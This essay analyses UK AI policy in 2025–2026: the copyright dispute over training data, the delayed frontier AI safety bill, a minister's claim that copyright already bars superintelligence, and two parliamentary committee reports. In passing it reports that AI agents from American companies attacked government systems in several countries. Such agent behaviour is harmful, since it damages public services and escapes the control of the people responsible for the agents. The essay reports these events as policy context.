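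The government published its report in March 2026, just within the nine-month deadline, and said that an opt-out was no longer its preferred option, but it did not choose another. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which more than 10,000 people signed, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data in enough detail for creators to identify their own work. In its reply of 27 August, the government explained that it had not chosen an option because the creative industries supported more transparency but disagreed about what companies should disclose and how disclosure would work. It would therefore review best practice before deciding whether to legislate.

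Authors had preserved existing copyright law, which was a considerable achievement given what the government originally wanted, but they still had no new way to find out whether a company had broken it.

### Whether copyright held up the safety bill

The bill on frontier models had already been delayed before Kidron's amendment reached the Commons in May. Under the bill, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the Conservatives founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, would have vetted new models. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that the repeated delays were due to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration. Neither of two Labour sources blamed copyright. One said that there were still no firm proposals, and the other said that a bill had been ready before Christmas but that ministers worried about making Britain less attractive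 to AI companies.

The two subjects came together in June 2025, when ministers were planning a "comprehensive" AI bill that would include copyright rules and would not be ready until the following summer, according to reports cited in *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (Hockley, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026, which lists the government's planned legislation, contained no AI bill. The government had put AI measures into bills on particular sectors instead.

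| Date | What happened to the safety bill | Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Delayed until summer at the earliest | Fear of Washington's reaction and of deterring companies | Unnamed Labour sources |
| June 2025 | Merged into a plan for a wider bill, a year away | The wider bill would cover copyright too | Press reports |
| May 2026 | Left out of the King's Speech | AI measures would go into other bills | A law firm's reading of the speech |
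| September 2026 | AI minister rejects a bill on superintelligence | Copyright law and a shortage of computing power | Kanishka Narayan |
| December 2026 | Business secretary rejects a frontier AI law | Britain might lose access to the newest models | Jonathan Reynolds |

Copyright may well have contributed to the delay from June 2025, because a combined bill could not proceed until ministers had settled both halves. The minister's jigsaw speech, the day after Hockley's article, fits that account. But the safety bill was already late for another reason, and the government could have separated the two subjects again in March 2026, when it admitted that copyright needed more work. Fear of losing American goodwill or American models is the better explanation, because it appears at both ends of the table.

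If the copyright dispute did delay safety legislation, it could have done so without anyone deciding that copyright mattered more. Ministers tied an unfinished safety bill to a dispute they couldn't resolve, and ended up with neither a bill nor a settlement. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes still called for a single AI bill covering every sector, for "citizens, creatives, consumers, innovators and investors" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A bill that broad would have wide support, but it would also give each group's opponents a reason to block it.

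### Narayan's argument

Pressure for a safety law grew in the autumn of 2026. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and AI agents from American companies had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

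At Labour's conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reports his two reasons: Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and "given the copyright position that we have" it was illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

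The claim about copyright is partly true but exaggerated. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating English law, which makes training data expensive but doesn't forbid any type of model. A developer may train on its own material or on material it has licensed. British law is still stricter than the American rulings so far. Judge Alsup allowed Anthropic to buy second-hand books, scan them and train on the scans, whereas a British company doing this for a commercial product would need the copyright owners' permission. A start-up probably couldn't collect enough text on those terms, but a very rich company might. The government also says it wants to support the market in licences, and a better market would reduce the amount of training that Narayan's "ban" prevents.

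His claim was also limited to large language models built on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Developers improve those models by training them on more books, but also by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which takes far less copied text. A dangerous system might therefore not need many unlicensed books.

Even where training infringes copyright, it is unlikely to be a crime. Buyers explained that owners generally enforce their rights by suing. A court can order a developer to stop, so a civil case might in principle end a training run. But the owner decides whether to sue, and may well drop the case if the company pays her. She has no reason to consider whether the model could help someone make a virus. English law also has no statutory damages, so the threat of a lawsuit is weaker than in America.

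The owner also has to know that the company copied her work. If Narayan wants copyright law to prevent dangerous training, he needs something like the disclosure duty that the government resisted for five weeks in 2025.

### What Getty could not prove

*Getty Images v. Stability AI* shows a larger weakness in the argument. Getty sued in London over how Stability AI, a London company, had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion. But by the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain and abandoned that claim. It also dropped its claims about the pictures the model produced.

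That left secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else made, for example by importing pirated DVDs. The High Court rejected this claim in November 2025 because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Gregor Schmid, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told Breese that he knew of no leading British case on training AI with protected material. Narayan was therefore presenting as settled law a question that the courts have not yet had to decide.

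Under the High Court's reasoning, a company can employ its researchers in London, train a model on computers in another country and bring the finished model back. It could also download a model that a foreign company has released and train it further in Britain on data it owns. A copyright owner would have a better argument against a model that stored long passages of text, but that argument would depend on what the model had memorised, which has little to do with how dangerous it is.

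### Whether a ban at home would help

Even if copyright law stopped all frontier training in Britain, the risk would hardly change, because American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models. They would still have built the agents that attacked foreign governments in 2026.

Copyright law also doesn't determine who is responsible when a foreign AI system causes damage in Britain. James Arnott, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that an AI agent apparently can't be held liable for fraud under British law. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, argued that responsibility had to fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since only they could have changed the outcome. A statute could establish that responsibility.

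Narayan's defenders could reply that a British ban on building superintelligence would be as useless as copyright law against systems built in California. This is a fair objection to a ban that covers only domestic development, but it applies equally to the ban he said already existed. If stopping British companies from building superintelligence makes Britain safer, a clear prohibition would do it better than copyright law. If it doesn't, copyright law is still no substitute for a law on foreign systems.

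The government was also trying to remove both obstacles Narayan cited, limited data-centre capacity and copyright law. He put Britain's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and wanted more by the end of the decade so that the country could build some models of its own. The former science department had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts. The government had also spent 15 months proposing a copyright exception that would have made most of this training legal, so it's hard to believe that ministers regarded copyright as a defence against superintelligence.

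Narayan's remark probably mattered less than it seemed to. He made it at a conference event, and his long written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), did not mention copyright. The remark may even have helped authors a little. Developers often call the law on training uncertain, and campaigners can now quote a minister who said that training a frontier model in Britain without permission is illegal. But his words don't bind a court, and he offered no help with enforcement.

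### Which minister is responsible

The 2026 reorganisation of Whitehall is better evidence of competition. The government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on both AI safety and copyright. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade answered the August petition on training data. Narayan made his October statement from the Cabinet Office. The culture department added "Digital" to its name and had a minister for the creative industries, Ian Murray.

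On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Murray to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. She pointed out in the letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), that the culture department had promised only to "work with other departments" on the issue. The government had planned to start a consultation that summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of someone's voice or appearance, and she asked when it would begin. Her other questions were about a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, support for small creators who want to sell licences, and the review of training-data transparency.

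AI safety policy did not have this problem. The day before Dinenage wrote, Narayan announced plans for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents, work on ways to verify developers' claims, and an extension of a programme that used AI to find weaknesses in government software. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reported directly to the prime minister, and AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. Narayan's statement covered some present harms, including deepfake fraud and AI tools that make naked pictures of people, but not copyright or data protection.

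The culture department was also helping to plan the response to AI incidents, which could have directly delayed the consultation on replicas if the same officials were supposed to prepare it. The reorganisation is a more likely cause of the delay, because civil servants who have just changed departments tend to miss deadlines on every subject. The government had also been slow to decide about copyright before the reorganisation. Still, the reorganisation left safety with a taskforce and a clear line to the prime minister, while an experienced committee chair couldn't tell who was in charge of copyright.

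### Safety powers in a cyber bill

On 12 October, Narayan said he was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water, could deal better with AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, for instance through reports of near misses. The government added an AI safety measure to the bill on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In 2025, it had refused to add an AI copyright measure to another bill that was mainly about something else.

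Telecompaper presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, by contrast describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and impose sanctions if they refuse. If an energy company relied on an American model, the government could treat the developer as a critical supplier. Smith opposes the clause, so she has reason to stress its breadth. But both descriptions may be accurate, because the effect of a broad power depends on the regulations ministers make under it.

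Smith also objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it. In 2025, by contrast, ministers had told Kidron's supporters that a data bill was the wrong place for a rule on training data and that copyright needed a proper process of its own.

The comparison is a little unfair to ministers, since an AI agent breaking into a water company is obviously a matter for a cybersecurity bill. The clause also doesn't seem to have displaced a copyright measure, because the government had none ready. This largely fits Kingdon's theory. After the summer's incidents, politicians were paying attention to rogue agents, and a suitable bill happened to be in the Lords. In 2025, politicians were also paying attention to copyright and had a suitable bill, but the government didn't want the proposed solution.

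### Two committees, two reports

Two parliamentary committees asked for much more that autumn. The first, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The report concentrated on discrimination, privacy and data protection, and the difficulty of getting a remedy for a machine's mistake. Its examples included face recognition in public places and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

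The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for an AI bill, a single regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and prior approval for other high-risk uses. It also says Parliament should strengthen the rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR. The 2025 Act had loosened those rules while Parliament argued about copyright.

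The Commons business committee began its inquiry in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety. It also questioned representatives of four AI companies, and said it would examine the new protections in the cyber bill, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It published its first report five weeks later, on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for frontier AI:

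1. no definition of acceptable harms and risks
2. no legal power for the government to get access to models
3. no independent check on companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies
5. no requirement to prove safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or stop a model's use
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, as when a company publishes a model's weights
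9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee treated these as only part of the problem. It suggested five approaches that might all be necessary: a framework of digital rights with protections and remedies for individuals, targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misuse, and international agreement.

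| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Discrimination, privacy and remedies | Safety of the most capable models |
| Time from start to report | 14 months | 5 weeks, with some earlier evidence |
| Before release | Prior approval for high-risk systems | Access for government, proof of safety, power to stop |
| After something goes wrong | Easier redress, more responsibility for developers | Incident reports, liability and redress |
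| Personal data | Stronger rules on automated decisions | Part of a wider framework of digital rights |
| Copyright | No section of its own | No section of its own |

The business committee's speed reflects how urgent safety had become. Its report has about 14 pages on the ten gaps and two on digital rights, though it is the first of a series and later reports may correct the balance. Despite their different subjects, both committees noted that AISI has no legal powers and depends on companies' cooperation. Both wanted the state to be able to act before a company releases a dangerous system, and wanted developers to bear more of the responsibility when people are harmed. A regulator inspecting a model for bias would need much the same legal access as one checking whether it could help someone make bioweapons.

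Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, published a report on discrimination and privacy in the same week that more than 70 of his colleagues supported his proposed ban on superintelligence. He, at least, was concerned about both present harms and catastrophic risk. Authors may benefit less, because a law based on these two reports could leave the use of training data unchanged.

### Reynolds and the fear of losing access

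Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and that no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). He thought compulsory independent tests before release would be counter-productive. Officials also feared that a new regulator would make AISI lose its early access to American models. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argued that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

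Reynolds had a point about AISI, because companies share unreleased models with it voluntarily and can stop. His wider fear has less support. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7 per cent. The EU has the AI Act, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. A badly designed British law could do more damage, particularly if developers cared less about a smaller market, but the figures don't suggest that regulation would cut Britain off from new models.
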